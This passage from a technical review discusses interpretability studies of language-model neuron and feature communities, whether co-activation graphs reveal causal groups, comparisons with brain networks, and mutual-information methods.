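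Other communities complete LaTeX commands, close brackets, copy names from earlier in the text or multiply numbers. Most communities do less impressive things. An automated classification put 42% of communities in a class for common phrases such as "each other" and 20% in a class for suppressing particular words.

### One member or several

Shilov and colleagues tested all 64 combinations of the six neurons in the "an" community. With all six off, the average KL divergence was 4.56. Keeping only the strongest neuron on reduced it to 0.68, and adding one more reduced it to 0.07, almost as low as with all six. Removing any one neuron from the full group, even the strongest, made almost no difference. They call this redundant voting because several neurons promote the same result and can partly replace each other.

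In one community that copies names, however, removing a single neuron raised the KL divergence from 0.05 to 7.37. Switching off the whole community can't distinguish these two cases, so it doesn't show that every member is necessary.

Deng and colleagues compared steering the model with each of their country groups to steering it with only the group's most influential feature. The single feature switched the model to a different country 83% of the time, versus 96% for the whole group. When they changed both the country and the question, the rates were 75% and 90%.

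### Does co-activation find these groups?

The communities found by Shilov and colleagues pass more tests than the others, but their edges measure shared influence on predictions. To test whether activations alone would have worked, the researchers repeated the search with one million prompts and different ways of choosing the top five neurons in each layer.

| How the neurons were chosen | Prompts explained |
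|---|---|
| Activation and effect on the prediction | 9.9% |
| Effect on the prediction only | 6.3% |
| Size of activation | 2.7% |
| Activation compared with the neuron's usual level | 2.5% |
| Neurons shuffled between the original communities | 2.9% |

Communities found from activations alone did no better than shuffled ones. The shuffled communities were a demanding comparison because they contained neurons already known to influence predictions. Still, this is the most direct evidence that neurons that are strongly active together often don't jointly produce a particular prediction. The experiment didn't test SAE features or a network that uses a neuron's full range of activations.

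The groups also differ in content. Co-activation often separates text by subject or genre, as with the code and prose lobes in *The Geometry of Concepts*. Only 9% of Shilov and colleagues' communities concern a topic, and these account for 3% of the prompts explained by the classified communities. Grammar communities are rarer but account for 15% of those prompts. For example, features for football and league tables may fire together in thousands of articles, but the choice between "is" and "are" depends on other units.

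Bhandari, Chen and Gao (2025), in *Unraveling the cognitive patterns of Large Language Models through module communities*, tested whether communities are useful for training. They pruned large parts of three Llama-based models to find which skills each part mattered for, and linked the parts according to those skills. They then trained only the community that matched a particular skill. This changed the weights more than training random parts of the same total size, but it didn't clearly improve accuracy, and training all parts worked best.

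### The best case for a comparison with the brain

Many of these studies took their methods from neuroscience, where researchers also link units with correlated activity. Deng and Jin make the broadest comparison. They report that co-activation networks in two Gemma 3 models have four properties known from the cortex, at similar values:

- small-world structure
- communities
- hubs with far more connections than most nodes, following a scale-free pattern
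- a mismatch between which units are active together and which are physically connected.

They also found that hubs and communities had interpretable roles, related to tokenisation, syntax, meaning and word forms, and suggest that learning to predict text pushes models towards a cortex-like organisation. If so, the two may be similar because both have to combine specialised processing with communication between distant parts.

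The synergistic-core study makes the comparison between models and brains more convincing because it compares more than the shape of a graph. Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues followed a procedure that Luppi and colleagues had used on the human brain. In the brain, redundancy dominates in sensory and motor regions, while synergy dominates in the association regions between them, much as it peaks in the models' middle layers. The brain's synergy and redundancy networks also differ in shape in the same way as the models' do.

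Disrupting synergistic heads impairs the models most, and Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues cite evidence of a similar pattern in the brain, where synergistic regions are the most vulnerable in loss of consciousness.

Bhandari and colleagues expected that skills of the same kind, such as memory or language, would fall into the same communities, as they would if models were organised like the human brain. They found no clear match between kinds of skill and communities, and consider the models more like the brains of birds and small mammals, in which specialised regions depend heavily on each other.

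### Why a random system can look like a brain

The main objection is that some of these properties come from how researchers build the graph. *Small-world topology of functional connectivity in randomly connected dynamical systems* (Hlinka, Hartman and Paluš, 2012) demonstrated this with a simulated system that had no special organisation, just 100 units with a random 10% of pairs connected. Each unit's activity depended on its own and its neighbours' activity at the previous step, plus noise.

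A correlation graph can look small-world even when the real connections are random. Hlinka and colleagues recorded 300 steps of a randomly connected system and kept the 10% of pairs with the highest correlations. The resulting graph had a clustering coefficient of 0.24, compared with 0.11 for the true connections. The average path lengths were almost equal, at 2.3 and 2.2, so the correlation graph had a small-world index of about 2.

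The extra clustering comes from shared neighbours. If A is the matrix of connection strengths, the covariances between the units' activities are

I + A² + A⁴ + A⁶ + …

where I is the identity matrix. A² adds up the two-step routes between each pair of units, A⁴ the four-step routes, and so on. Two units with many neighbours in common can therefore be strongly correlated without being connected, and an edge between them closes several triangles.

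More data would not solve the problem, because these are the true covariances. In other simulations the index reached the hundreds. Comparing the graph with random graphs that kept each node's number of edges reduced the effect but didn't remove it. Hlinka and colleagues expect the same problem with any measure for which two strong relations tend to imply a third. That includes MI, so replacing correlation with MI would not answer the objection.

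The objection also applies to the brain. Many published brain networks come from correlated activity rather than physical connections, and their small-world indices, from about 1.5 to several tens, are within the range that random systems can produce. Hlinka and colleagues don't dispute that the brain's physical connections form a small world. If researchers build graphs of a brain and a language model in the same way, the two may have similar indices because of the shared method.

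The other properties need controls too. Features that fire often can become hubs, and the untrained OLMo model that Fernando and Guitchounts studied had communities. A mismatch between co-activation and connections is hard to interpret within one layer, because features in the same layer aren't connected. Sun and colleagues build a "structural connectome" from the weights between features in different layers, which is closer to the brain's physical connections.

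*Clustering coefficients for correlation networks* (2018) recommends comparing correlation networks with random graphs that have the high clustering typical of correlations. *A Path Already Walked*, a position paper on using brain-network methods for language models, asks researchers to state in advance what would count against a claim. A small-world claim would fail if graphs with the same architecture but no learned structure had the same small-world index, and a claim about communities would fail if the communities matched independently labelled functions no better than chance.

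The objection is weaker against the synergistic core, because the method alone can't explain why the peak in the middle layers appears only during training, or why disrupting synergistic heads does more damage. The method could still explain why redundancy networks divide clearly into communities. If A is redundant with B, and B with C, then A tends to be redundant with C, as with correlation. This would produce tightly connected groups in a brain or a model, whatever it was doing.

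### Which results depend on mutual information

Two of the results about groups come from MI itself. Bhalla and colleagues used normalised MI to find the 814 feature clusters in *Anatomy of Post-Training*, and tested them by predicting the effects of training, not by switching them off. The other result, the synergistic core, comes from decomposing MI. Interventions support it, but its units are attention heads and experts, not neurons or features.

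ICA is also related to MI, since making signals as independent as possible means minimising the MI between them. But this applies between whole functional networks, and doesn't imply that units in the same network have high MI with each other.

Repeating some of the other studies with MI would be more informative than repeating others. Many of the edges in Deng and colleagues' study would stay the same, because in their short prompts, two features that fire on the same single token get the highest possible score from both correlation and normalised MI.

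Using MI instead of standard deviations above chance to select edges could matter for rare neurons in Shilov and colleagues' data. Two neurons of average frequency that appear together 11 times are almost nine standard deviations above chance, which passes the threshold of eight. For common neurons, a result at that threshold would correspond to a 2N × MI value of about 64. The value for this rarer pair is only about 29, so a cut-off of 64 would remove the edge. The causal tests would still apply to any communities that remained.

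Zheng and colleagues' graphs would be the hardest to repeat with MI. MI could reveal nonlinear relations between coordinates that correlation misses, but a few hundred tokens are too few to estimate it well. With ten bins per coordinate and independent observations, the estimate would be too high by an average of about 0.16 nats for a 256-token text and 0.04 nats for a 1,024-token one. A probe could therefore be used to predict a text's length from its average edge weight, so the experiment would need longer texts of equal length.

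Deng and Jin's network is the most worth repeating, because its hubs could differ depending on whether raw MI, normalised MI or phi is used. A million tokens is enough to detect pairs of features that each fire on 0.1% of tokens and coincide 50 times as often as chance predicts, but not pairs that coincide only ten times as often. Hubs that appeared with all three measures, and in more text, would be good candidates for switching off.
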